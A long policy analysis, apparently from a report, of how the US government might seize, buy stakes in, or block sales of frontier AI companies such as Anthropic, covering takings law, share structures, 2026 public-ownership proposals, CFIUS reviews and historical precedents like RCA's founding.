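Valuing a frontier company became easier in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. It set the price at $83 a share on the 18th, with trading due to begin on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion, slightly more than the $1.4 trillion Anthropic had aimed for.

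The government has a lot of influence over that price. The Commerce Department could again forbid foreigners to use the company's best model, or the Pentagon could bar more contractors from dealing with it. If such measures cut the value of the shares by a quarter, a government that then bought the company at the market price would save about $375 billion.

In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the government may not benefit from a fall in value caused by the threat of the taking itself. If Anthropic's shares collapsed on news of a planned seizure, a judge should value them as if the news had never come out. Judges have also disregarded restrictions that a city imposed on land to make it cheaper to acquire. An AI company would ask for the same treatment if it could show that officials had planned the restriction and the purchase together.

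An owner is much harder to help when the property lost value because of a restriction that officials imposed for another reason. Regulation often lowers the value of businesses, and the government rarely has to compensate them. If the Commerce Department restricted a model because it feared Chinese spies, and different officials decided to seize the company a year later, a court might well accept the lower price. The company would have to prove what the first officials had intended. Anthropic proved an improper motive in the California case about its designation, but only because officials had put their resentment in writing. An administration that kept its motives out of writing could probably get at least part of the discount.

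A government willing to wait might avoid the Takings Clause. In jhallard's scenario, pressure from officials frightens investors until the company can no longer raise the money to pay for its computers. The government then offers guarantees and asks for board seats. Because the owners accepted a deal, they would struggle to claim that the government took their property.

### Two shares without economic value

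Porcaro suggests that a quicker way to pay less is to take only the shares that carry control. His first example is an invented company with 100 million shares, all of one kind, each worth $2. The government could seize every share for $200 million, or seize 51 per cent for $102 million and still choose the directors. The other shareholders would then hold 49 million shares in a company they could not influence.

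The shareholders would probably dispute the price, since buyers usually have to pay more than the market price to get control of a company. If a court added 30 per cent, for example, the whole company would cost $260 million. The remaining shareholders might also claim that the government had in effect taken their shares too. Porcaro thinks they would have a decent case if the government shut the company down, and a weaker one if it ran the business much as before.

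Buying 51 per cent of the ordinary shares would not work at Anthropic, because the public's shares can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the votes. Two other shares carry control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes both:

| | Class T | Class F |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company | A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders |
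| Power | Elects a majority of the board | Has 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the choice of the other directors |
| Right to profits | None | None |

A government that held both shares could appoint the whole board and decide almost every shareholder vote. Neither share entitles its owner to any of the company's profits, so Porcaro asks what the government would have to pay for them. He doubts a court would set the price at zero, because control of Anthropic is obviously worth something, but he thinks it might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation the company then hoped to reach. If a court valued control at 5 per cent of that valuation, for instance, the government would owe $70 billion.

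The government might even owe much less, because courts look at what the owner lost. The trust exists to supervise the company and could not have sold its share at a profit. The founders would lose power but keep their ordinary stock, about 240 million shares each according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each founder's holding was worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. The founders would certainly argue that their votes had protected the value of that stock, and a court would have no market price to help it judge the claim.

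The ordinary shareholders might get nothing, since the government would not have taken their shares. They also never had control to lose. The filing warned them that they would generally be unable to affect any vote and that the trust might act against their financial interests. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may pursue its stated public purpose even when that reduces profits. Porcaro therefore considers the shareholders' claim surprisingly weak.

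He may underestimate it a little. Shareholders accepted the risk that trustees and founders with a known purpose would sometimes put other things ahead of profit, but not the risk that the company's regulator, which is also a customer, would take over the board and perhaps order the company to serve the Pentagon at cost. A judge could also look past the form of the transaction and conclude that a government which takes the power to run a $1.5 trillion business has taken the business. Porcaro himself expects courts to be sceptical of such a novel approach. If the president acted without Congress, none of this would matter, because the founders and the trust could make the same argument that the steel companies made in 1952.

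The shares might also be less useful to the government than they look. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If that rule still applied after the seizure, the founders might be able to destroy the share by resigning from that company. Officials would have about three months to change the rule, and the founders would be in court throughout that time.

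The government would have trouble controlling the company if it took only the trust's share. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no provision in the charter that applied before the public offering that let other shareholders override the trust. That seems to have changed, because Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. A government with a majority on the board but without the founders' votes could therefore be overruled by the founders and employees it was trying to control.

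### Whether the company would still work

Truman could leave the steel managers in place because they knew how to make steel and did not object to making it. The managers of a seized AI company might not know how to make a good model reliably, and they might object to making one. jhallard says that the companies at the frontier have no settled method for making a good model. Teams choose settings for very expensive training runs partly by intuition, and sometimes cannot explain why a run went well. A new board could order the next model, but it could not give another team written instructions for building it.

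The board could not order anyone to stay, either. Many of the most important researchers are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, according to jhallard, so the government could not easily hold them with higher pay. Some chose their employer because of its views on safety, and they would be the first to leave if a new board wanted those views dropped. In jhallard's scenario, before anyone resigns, people stop working late, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves, and a job the government demanded takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people then leave within a month, and each departure forces a reorganisation that slows everyone else down.

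The harm to the country would depend partly on where the staff went. If the government seized one company, most of its staff could move to American competitors, and the United States would keep their skills. If it seized all the leading companies at once, staff who left would have no similar employer to join in the United States, and those with foreign passports might go abroad.

Officials could try to give the seized assets to a more cooperative company. jhallard expects this to work fairly well with processors, which another developer could start using within weeks if it had the buildings and power for them. It would work less well with methods, because an improvement designed for one company's models may not suit another's.

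A government that seized a frontier company might not get the processors, because these companies rent much of their computing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he includes purchases that are not leases. If the government took Anthropic's own assets, it would have to make new agreements with the owners of the data centres, some of which are among the largest companies in the world, or seize the data centres as well. If it took the controlling shares instead, the contracts would normally continue unless they let the supplier withdraw after a change of control.

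The government would then have to make sure that the company could pay for its computing commitments. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash in the October filing, and Anthropic's November share sale raised about $79 billion more before fees. Together these cover roughly a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers and investors, who might leave a company that the government had just seized. Foreign customers would have particular reason to leave, since the new owner would be the government that cut them off in June. The Treasury might acquire control for $70 billion and then have to find several times as much to keep the computers running.

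jhallard expects investors to lower the value of the whole AI industry as soon as the government shows that it is willing to seize one company. The Takings Clause would not compensate the other companies, because the government would not have taken anything from them. Lower valuations would later mean that fewer data centres get built.

jhallard's account is useful because few people with experience inside a frontier company have written about seizure at all. But it deliberately leaves the law aside, and no government has ever seized a frontier AI company, so nobody knows how many researchers would resign or how quickly the work would slow down. jhallard also imagines a government that bullies a company over its principles in peacetime. Researchers might react quite differently after an attack on the United States, when some would see the work as a duty. The railways kept their managers and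 their workers in 1917, though railway workers had fewer other offers.

The account may also be going out of date as companies automate their research. Mowshowitz writes that this automation is now the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company believes it will lose to its competitors without it. If the plan succeeds, officials who seize the company in a few years may need the cooperation of only a few dozen people and a great deal of rented computing power.

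## Government shares and the argument over public ownership

A government can become part-owner of a company without seizing anything if the owners agree. It can buy new shares, ask for shares in return for a grant or a permit, or accept them as a gift. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of federal grants for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of just under 10 per cent in the company. Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 per cent by the following July, though chip shares had risen across the industry, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). By then several people in Washington, and at least one AI company, wanted the public to own part of the AI industry too.

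### The proposals of 2026

Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested government shareholdings to the administration in early 2025, according to an unnamed person cited in Dlouhy and Hordern's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. In April 2026 OpenAI publicly recommended a "Public Wealth Fund" that would let people share directly in the growth AI brings, but left policymakers and the industry to work out how to fill it.

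Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed a law to finance a sovereign wealth fund. On 1 June he described a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, which they would pay in stock. He called the stock "far more valuable" than the profits, according to Thomson Reuters. The text of his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act followed on 18 June. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, including those that run data centres or make advanced robots. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them so that the public received a share only of the AI part, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*.

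Sanders estimated that the fund would hold $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 per cent a year, or more than $1,000 for every American, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. But young companies that reinvest everything pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. That is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. If the shares halved in value, so would the fund, and the payments to Americans would presumably shrink too.

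President Trump spoke about the idea on 5 June, between Sanders's speech and his bill. He told reporters on Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the companies. He said he had spoken to all the companies and expected to meet their executives the following week. Lichtenberg understood him to mean shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Trump gave no percentage and did not explain how the government would get the shares. The news site NOTUS had reported the day before that officials and executives were discussing voluntary transfers, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

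The three companies reacted differently:

- **OpenAI** made an offer. At the start of July the *Financial Times* reported that it had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. The report relied on two unnamed people, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* notes. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same percentage to a shared fund. The Decoder explains that the model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays dividends to residents.
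- **Anthropic** supported the general aim but offered no shares. It had proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", investment accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs are exposed to AI. A source told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a government shareholding, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). That is hard to square with Trump's claim to have spoken to all the companies, unless he had talked to Anthropic about a partnership in vaguer terms.
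- **xAI** does not seem to have responded publicly.

According to Roll Call (2026), Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. In an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the leading AI companies. Asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had with Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump put the government's gain on Intel at about $60 billion. No deal for shares in the AI companies was known by early December.

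Giving the government a stake in Anthropic has become more complicated because the company sold shares to the public in November. At the offering price, 5 per cent of the company would be worth about $75 billion. If Anthropic issued new shares and gave them to the government, every other shareholder would own a smaller part of the company, and some would surely object.

### What a minority share controls

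Ordinary shareholders elect directors and vote on a few large decisions, such as mergers. A shareholder with 5 per cent of the votes can't outvote a united majority. Owning shares also doesn't give a shareholder access to model weights or a say in when the company releases a model. A government that wants these powers has to negotiate for them separately.

The government has more power over U.S. Steel, where it holds a single "golden share", than over Intel, where it holds more than 400 million shares. At Intel, it took no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the directors in most cases. The U.S. Steel share carries vetoes over certain decisions, and the administration has already used it to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute.

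Even a large holding might give the government little control of Anthropic, because the public's shares carry less than half the votes. With 5 per cent of the ordinary stock, the government would have roughly 2.5 per cent of the votes. Under Sanders's bill it would own half the stock but have only about a quarter of the votes, and the company's trust would still elect most of the directors. Sanders wants the fund to be able to block decisions that could harm Americans. The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) reports that an independent seven-person commission would hold the fund's voting shares. The law would also have to override Anthropic's share structure for the commission to block anything there.

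A small shareholding may influence the government more than it influences the company. When OpenAI's offer became public, the White House was still deciding when the company could release GPT-5.6 widely. Axios observed that a government with 5 per cent of OpenAI would have a financial interest in that decision. The administration cleared the model about a week later. There is no evidence that the offer affected the decision, but if the government had already owned the shares, a competitor could reasonably have suspected that they did. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the proposal a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might also want government contracts.

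### The Pentagon's shareholdings

When the administration took shares in Intel, it could cite the CHIPS Act, through which Congress had funded support for chipmakers. The legal basis for the Pentagon's holdings is more doubtful. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) traces them from mid-2025, when the Pentagon announced a $400 million purchase of 15 per cent of MP Materials, which mines rare earths. It then took 10 per cent of Trilogy Metals and 40 per cent of a smelting venture with Korea Zinc. In January 2026 it announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris, which makes solid rocket motors.

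The Pentagon has never clearly explained what law allowed these purchases. The White House evidently had doubts at first, because its budget office asked Congress to add the power to the annual defence bill. Congress did not, and the Pentagon went ahead anyway. When senators asked for the legal justification at a hearing, an assistant secretary said the department would submit it "again" but refused to say when.

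Press examines the two laws that officials seem to rely on. One is Title III of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president "make provision" for purchases of industrial resources and for developing production. Officials could argue that buying shares is one way to develop production. But the president must first personally certify that there is a shortfall industry won't fix in time, and must notify Congress. Congress must also approve spending above $50 million in advance, and every one of these purchases exceeds that amount. The president can waive these steps in some circumstances, but nobody has disclosed a certificate, a notice or a waiver. The Act's original requisition power also weakens the argument, because that power would have been largely unnecessary if "make provision" already let the president acquire parts of companies.

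The other law governs a Pentagon fund for the defence industry. In 2025 Congress gave the fund more than $8 billion, some of it for "investments" in critical minerals and rocket motors. Buying shares is a form of investment, but in December Congress amended the law to list the ways the Pentagon may spend the money, and the list does not include buying shares.

A court may never decide the question, because the companies that received the money won't sue and outsiders usually can't show that the purchase harmed them. Press identifies one possible exception. The Pentagon buys rocket motors from a business it partly owns, so a competing manufacturer that lost a contract could argue that the Pentagon had a financial interest in the winner. No court has ruled on such a claim.

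An AI shareholding could lead to the same kind of case, for example if the Pentagon owned part of OpenAI and gave it a contract that Anthropic also wanted. The legal basis for the shareholding would probably be weaker as well, because a president would struggle to certify that private industry could not pay for frontier AI when investors had just put about $79 billion into a single company. Axios thought a deal with the AI companies would probably require an act of Congress. OpenAI's offer to give the shares away wouldn't remove that requirement, since only Congress can authorise payments to households from the Treasury.

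The Senate's version of the next defence bill would let the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital buy shares, with limits on the amounts and the industries. Press would go further and confine such purchases to businesses that private investors have failed to support. By that test the government has no reason to invest in the leading AI companies. But OpenAI and Sanders wanted to share out AI's profits rather than raise money for it, and Sanders also wanted to influence the companies' decisions. A rule about market failure doesn't settle whether the government should seek either profit-sharing or public influence.

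### Two forecasts from 2024

Two years before these proposals, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his long essay *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would recognise the importance of superintelligence and have some form of project to build it. The best-known comparison for such a project is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner thought it absurd that a government would leave a weapon like superintelligence to a start-up, and expected the work to move to secure sites under national security control.

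Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke responded by forecasting soft nationalisation. They thought a single government project was unlikely because the industry was too large and expensive to absorb, policymakers believed in competition, and officials could protect national security by cheaper means. They listed thirteen sets of measures that the government might combine as its worries grew, including government liaisons in companies, limits on which customers companies could serve, security clearances and government shareholdings. They treated full ownership as the last resort.

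Events so far fit Cheng and Katzke's account better. In 2026 officials reviewed models before release, used export law to choose who could receive Mythos 5, and proposed security clearances for cryptographic researchers, while the companies stayed in private hands. The government also kept buying from several competitors. If anything, it moved faster than in Cheng and Katzke's illustrative scenarios, which they did not offer as predictions. In those scenarios, AI staff get security clearances only after a Chinese weapons breakthrough in late 2029.

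They were wrong to expect that Washington would not slow American AI research without an international agreement that included China. The NSA reportedly asked for a pause in cryptography research with no such agreement in place. They also assumed that national security would drive each step, but the share proposals of 2026 came mostly from worries about jobs and wealth, and Judge Lin found that some of the measures against Anthropic were retaliation for the company's criticism.

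Cheng and Katzke's forecast was also much easier to satisfy. It covered thirteen sets of measures, some as mild as a government contract, so almost any active policy would partly confirm it. A reader objected at the time that many heavily regulated industries would fit the description, and Cheng and Katzke agreed that the term did not suit the milder measures.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed yet, because its date has not arrived. Trump's answer to TIME makes formal nationalisation less likely before 2028, but the forecast never required it. Aschenbrenner thought the companies might join "voluntarily", in an arrangement like the one between the Pentagon and its big contractors. The forecast does require their separate efforts to merge into one. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still competing for customers and staff, and no such merger was in sight. He was more accurate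 about the mood among officials, who began to treat frontier models as a matter for the security agencies after Mythos Preview.

### Whether the public should own AI companies

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few very rich men. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Outsiders can't look inside the companies, so they can't tell whether such warnings are honest or a way of raising the share price. Ackerman argues that either possibility is a reason to take the companies away from their owners.

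He also has little faith in regulation that the companies help to write. His example is a draft bill backed by Anthropic, which by his account would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He unfairly presents this as permission to kill up to 50 people, when a threshold for banning a product in advance doesn't excuse harm below it. But he has a point that the regulated company has a lot of influence over the threshold.

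*No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) answers readers who feared a generous buyout like the French nationalisations of the 1980s. Ackerman writes that the owners "should get nothing" and that the Defense Production Act "can be the lever". Neither the current Act nor the Constitution allows the government to take a company without paying its owners. Having to pay them would make his plan much more expensive, but his argument about who should control the technology doesn't depend on the price.

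Supporters of a single government project also point to the dangers of competition between companies. Companies that race each other are tempted to shorten their safety tests and may guard their models badly. A single project with no domestic rival could use part of its lead to work more carefully, and the government would have only one set of weights to protect. This argument assumes that the project would choose to be careful, but officials who believed that China was close behind might hurry as much as the companies do now.

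Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks competition makes the American AI industry good. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so he wants many companies to try them and succeed or fail in the market. Some of today's leaders were unknown a few years ago. If the government were a part-owner, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which uses to allow, and companies would spend their effort on pleasing officials. He expects this to weaken the United States against China, whose system he thinks Americans would be copying.

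Ackerman could reply that competition shows what customers will pay for, which may not be what is safe. If a model might help to kill thousands of people, learning through failure, as markets ordinarily do, is too dangerous. Thierer's picture of many small experimenters also fits the frontier less well each year, since only a handful of companies can pay for the largest training runs. Thierer could answer that a handful of developers is still better than one, because their models can be checked against each other. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute and other outside testers could compare it with OpenAI's models, whereas a single national developer's model would have no comparable domestic rival.

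David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, is more worried about politics. In a post quoted in Ma's article, he said he could "almost support" Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public about jobs. But he warned conservatives that a government AI would "curate reality" and could be used to rewrite history, enforce an ideology, watch citizens and make public benefits depend on approved behaviour. Thierer makes a similar argument about speech. If a government can use a share in a steel company to keep a plant open, it could use a share in an AI company to change its model's answers about the president.

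Thierer's best example shows that a government can put political pressure on a company without owning it. He describes how Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened private broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the war with Iran. The Commerce Department also cut off Anthropic's models for eighteen days, although the government owned no shares in the company. Ackerman and Sanders could argue that private ownership has failed to keep the state out, and that the public now faces the dangers of political influence without the votes or the money that shares would bring. A public commission that had to explain its decisions might even be better than private letters and telephone calls.

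Sacks could fairly reply that Anthropic was able to challenge the Pentagon in court, and won part of its case, because its directors did not answer to the defence secretary. A state-owned company would have nobody to bring such a case. The independence of Sanders's seven commissioners would therefore matter more than the percentage of shares they held. If a president could easily replace them, they would add to his power, and nobody can know how independent they would be until a president has tested them.

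On management, Thierer cites reports by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that politicians interfere in state-owned companies and use them for patronage. He also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once set airline fares and routes in the United States. The economist Alfred Kahn, who ran it in the 1970s, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that it should be abolished. Because the airlines were private, this is better evidence about detailed regulation than about ownership. Intel's rising share price doesn't prove that governments manage companies well either, because the government had agreed not to run the company. General Motors is a closer test, since the government took about 61 per cent of it in 2009 and replaced its chief executive. The company recovered, though taxpayers lost about $11 billion. But that was a four-year rescue of a failing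 carmaker, and no one in government had to decide how to train an AI model.

The argument about money is the easiest to separate from the others. Sanders holds that "AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity", so everyone should share in the wealth it creates. Thierer would rather use broad taxes, and Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, also favors taxation: "JUST. TAX. THEM." A tax on profits gives the government money without making it an owner of the companies it regulates. But a company may become enormously valuable years before it reports a large profit, and a shareholder gains from that rise at once. A fund with non-voting shares would capture the gain without interfering with the companies' managers, which is roughly what OpenAI seems to have had in mind. It would not address Ackerman's fear that the technology is too dangerous for its present owners.

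### Small shares and travel limits in China

The Chinese state controls the country's technology companies while owning very little of them, although Sacks and Thierer both point to China as the place where public ownership leads. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops AI models. The stake gave the firm the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors have since taken holdings of about the same size in subsidiaries of Alibaba, another leading AI developer. These holdings are too small to outvote other shareholders, so the state gets its influence from the board seat, the special rights attached to the shares, and the company's knowledge that officials could punish it in other ways.

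China also restricts travel by some of the people who build AI. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained. *The Information* reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the first described advice rather than a formal ban. Cheng and Katzke had listed limits on researchers' travel among the measures Washington might adopt, but the American government is not known to have tried this in 2026. Owning shares in an AI company would not give it the power to impose such limits, and a researcher who disliked having the government as a shareholder could still resign and work abroad.

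## Blocking the sale of a company or its technology

A government can influence who owns an AI company without buying any of it, by forbidding a sale. A buyer of the whole company gets the model weights, the methods and the right to appoint the managers. A minority shareholder gets some votes and perhaps a board seat, through which they may learn about unreleased models. A licensee gets no say in the company but can use the technology, and what they learn about how it works cannot be taken back. In the United States, a committee reviews foreign purchases of companies and shares, while licences fall mostly under the export rules. In Britain, one act covers all three kinds of deal.

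### A CFIUS review, step by step

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases for security risks. President Ford set it up in 1975, and Cooley's *CFIUS overview* explains that Congress wrote the review into law in 1988, as an amendment to the Defense Production Act. The Treasury chairs the committee, whose other members include the Pentagon and the Commerce, Energy and Justice departments. A review can have up to four stages:

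1. The buyer and the company file a short declaration, which is free, or a full notice, which can cost up to $300,000. CFIUS has 30 days to answer a declaration. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or reply that it cannot reach a conclusion.
2. Once CFIUS accepts a full notice, it has 45 days to review the deal.
3. It can then investigate for another 45 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* gives three reasons for doing so: a security risk remains, a foreign government controls the buyer, or the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control. In extraordinary circumstances the Treasury can add 15 days.
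4. If the committee still has concerns, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to announce a decision. Only the president can prohibit a deal outright.

Most deals that worry the committee end in conditions instead of a prohibition. The committee might, for example, require that only American citizens handle certain technology or that the government approve some of the directors. The government's golden share in U.S. Steel came out of a negotiation of this kind.

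The formal stages of a full notice can last 120 days. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) advises companies to expect a delay of three and a half to five months, including time to prepare the filing. The parties can also withdraw and file again, which restarts the review. These delays are long for an AI company whose best model may be out of date in a few months.

Parties to most deals can choose not to file with CFIUS, but the committee can examine a deal it never cleared even years after completion, and the president can order the buyer to sell. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr without filing, and had to sell it in 2020 under pressure from the committee. CFIUS can reopen a deal it has cleared only if the parties gave false information, left out something important, or seriously broke the conditions of the clearance.

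### Which AI businesses must file

Most compulsory filings involve a company with "critical technology" that it would need an American export licence to send to the foreign buyer. A filing is also compulsory if a foreign government owns at least 49 per cent of the buyer, and the buyer is acquiring at least 25 per cent of the votes in a company that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A chatbot company that holds health or financial details of more than a million people would probably meet the data test. Building AI does not by itself make a filing compulsory. Parties that must file have to do so at least 30 days before they complete the deal, and the fine for not filing can be as large as the value of the deal.

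The duty to file therefore depends partly on the export rules, which changed during 2026. The June licence order against Anthropic relied on a power over emerging technologies, which count as critical technology. While the order was in force, almost any foreign buyer seeking control of Anthropic would arguably have had to file. Now that both the order and the AI Diffusion Rule are gone, a private foreign buyer might have no duty to file before buying a frontier company, unless the company has other controlled technology, though it would still be reckless not to file.

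The rules define control as the power to decide important matters, such as whether to sell the main assets, close a site or dismiss senior managers, even if the holder never uses that power. They set no percentage for control, so a dominant minority shareholder or the holder of a special share can have it. An investor with 10 per cent or less is outside the rules if the investment is truly passive.

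Since 2018 CFIUS has also been able to review investments that fall short of control in companies with critical technology, infrastructure or data. It can do so if the investor gets a board seat, a right to observe board meetings, access to unpublished technical information, or a role in decisions about the technology. For an AI company these rights can matter more than the size of the stake, because a fund with 3 per cent that can see training methods could learn more than one with 15 per cent that gets only an annual report.

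CFIUS normally cannot review a simple licence because the foreign customer does not acquire a business. An early draft of the 2018 law would have covered some technology transfers to foreign partners, but American technology companies objected, and Congress left such transfers to the export rules.

### Broadcom's bid for Qualcomm

The government can block a takeover before the companies have agreed to it. In November 2017 Broadcom, a chipmaker then based in Singapore, offered more than $100 billion for Qualcomm, an American leader in mobile phone technology. Qualcomm's directors refused. Broadcom then asked Qualcomm's shareholders to elect six of its candidates to the eleven-member board at a meeting on 6 March 2018, so that a friendlier board could approve the sale.

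Qualcomm had quietly asked CFIUS in January to examine the contest. Two days before the meeting, the committee ordered Qualcomm to postpone it for at least 30 days. Treasury officials explained in a letter that they expected Broadcom to cut long-term research to raise profits, which they thought would weaken Qualcomm in 5G, the next generation of mobile networks, and help Chinese companies such as Huawei take the lead. On 12 March President Trump prohibited the takeover and disqualified Broadcom's candidates.

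Officials could use the same reasoning to block the sale of a frontier AI company. They would only have to show that a foreign buyer might spend too little on the next model, even if they could not show that it might steal the weights.

Broadcom had planned to move its legal home to the United States by early April, which would probably have put the bid beyond CFIUS's reach. It completed the move after the prohibition, and that July it agreed to buy the American software company CA Technologies for about $19 billion. CFIUS had no authority to review that purchase, although the managers who had worried officials in March were still running Broadcom.

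### The evidence a buyer can demand

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, in and around airspace that the Navy used for training. It notified CFIUS only afterwards. The committee ordered Ralls to stop construction, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects. Neither showed the company the evidence behind the orders.

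The law bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington held that they could review how the government had reached that decision. Ralls already owned the wind farm projects, so the government could not deprive it of them without due process. Officials had to notify Ralls of what they were doing, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. They did not have to disclose classified evidence, and the court did not consider whether Obama's decision was right. The two sides settled in 2015 on terms that let Ralls sell the wind farms.

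The buyer of an AI company might learn little from the same procedure. The NSA's tests of frontier models are classified, so the unclassified evidence could consist only of press reports and the company's own publications. A bidder that had not yet completed its purchase would also have a weaker claim than Ralls, whose rights came from property it already owned.

### The Navy and General Electric

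In 1919, before CFIUS existed, the US Navy wanted to keep a new radio transmitter out of British control. The Navy had run the country's long-distance radio during the war. The transmitter was General Electric's (GE) Alexanderson alternator, a fast-spinning generator that produced a steady radio wave on a single frequency. Most long-distance stations still used electric sparks, which spread the signal over many frequencies. The British Marconi company, the world's leading radio operator, needed the alternator to modernise its stations.

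The Navy had already stopped one such sale. In the spring of 1918 an officer learned that Marconi was about to pay $1.6 million for the patents of Federal Telegraph, a California company that made a rival transmitter. The Navy bought the patents itself for the same sum (Aitken, 1985, *The Continuous Wave*). That June the officer tried to get similar protection from GE without paying for it. He said the Navy would buy alternators only if GE promised not to sell them to anyone else in the United States or its possessions without government consent, even in peacetime. GE's negotiator saw no chance that the company would accept such a one-sided deal.

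By March 1919 the Marconi companies were ready to order at least 24 alternators at $125,000 each. They still disagreed with GE about royalties, and had offered $1 million in cash to avoid paying any. On 29 March GE's vice-president, Owen Young, told the acting secretary of the Navy, Franklin D. Roosevelt, about the negotiations. Aitken reads Young's letter as a warning that GE would sell unless the Navy stopped it. Roosevelt asked GE to consult the Navy before reaching an agreement.

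Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper went to GE's New York offices on 8 April. Bullard appealed to the directors as patriotic Americans not to give Britain a monopoly of world communications. Over lunch he told Young, as a "state secret", that President Wilson personally wanted the sale stopped. Aitken doubts that Wilson had been so specific, because a few days earlier Bullard had told Hooper that he had only a vague message from the president and did not know what it meant. GE ended the negotiations the day after the visit.

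The Navy had no legal power to veto the sale, but it temporarily controlled the stations, including the one in New Jersey where GE's alternators were working, and it owned useful patents. It also offered GE another customer, a new American radio company with government support. GE was already unsure that it wanted to sell to Marconi, which made the Navy's request easier to accept. Young later told the head of Marconi's American subsidiary that GE did so much business with the government that "even an office boy or a clerk" could stop it from negotiating. He may have exaggerated to excuse GE's withdrawal, but dependence on government business also gives officials influence over AI companies today.

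The Navy could not keep its side of the bargain because its secretary, Josephus Daniels, who wanted the government to own radio, would not sign a contract that seemed to create a private monopoly unless Congress approved it. GE went ahead anyway. In September it bought 364,826 shares in Marconi's American subsidiary from the British parent, whose directors feared that Congress would legislate against foreign control, according to Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October 1919 and took over the subsidiary's business a month later. Its charter allowed only American citizens to be directors or officers, and limited foreigners to 20 per cent of the voting stock. At the directors' invitation, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at their meetings.

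RCA put the American end of long-distance radio under American ownership, which was the Navy's main aim, but it did not keep GE's alternator transmitter from foreigners. GE helped install one at Marconi's station in Wales in 1920 and 1921, and Japan built its own from GE's blueprints. By then engineers could see that vacuum tubes would soon replace the alternator, so a permanent export ban would have protected a machine with only a few commercial years left.

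### Britain and the Manchester licence

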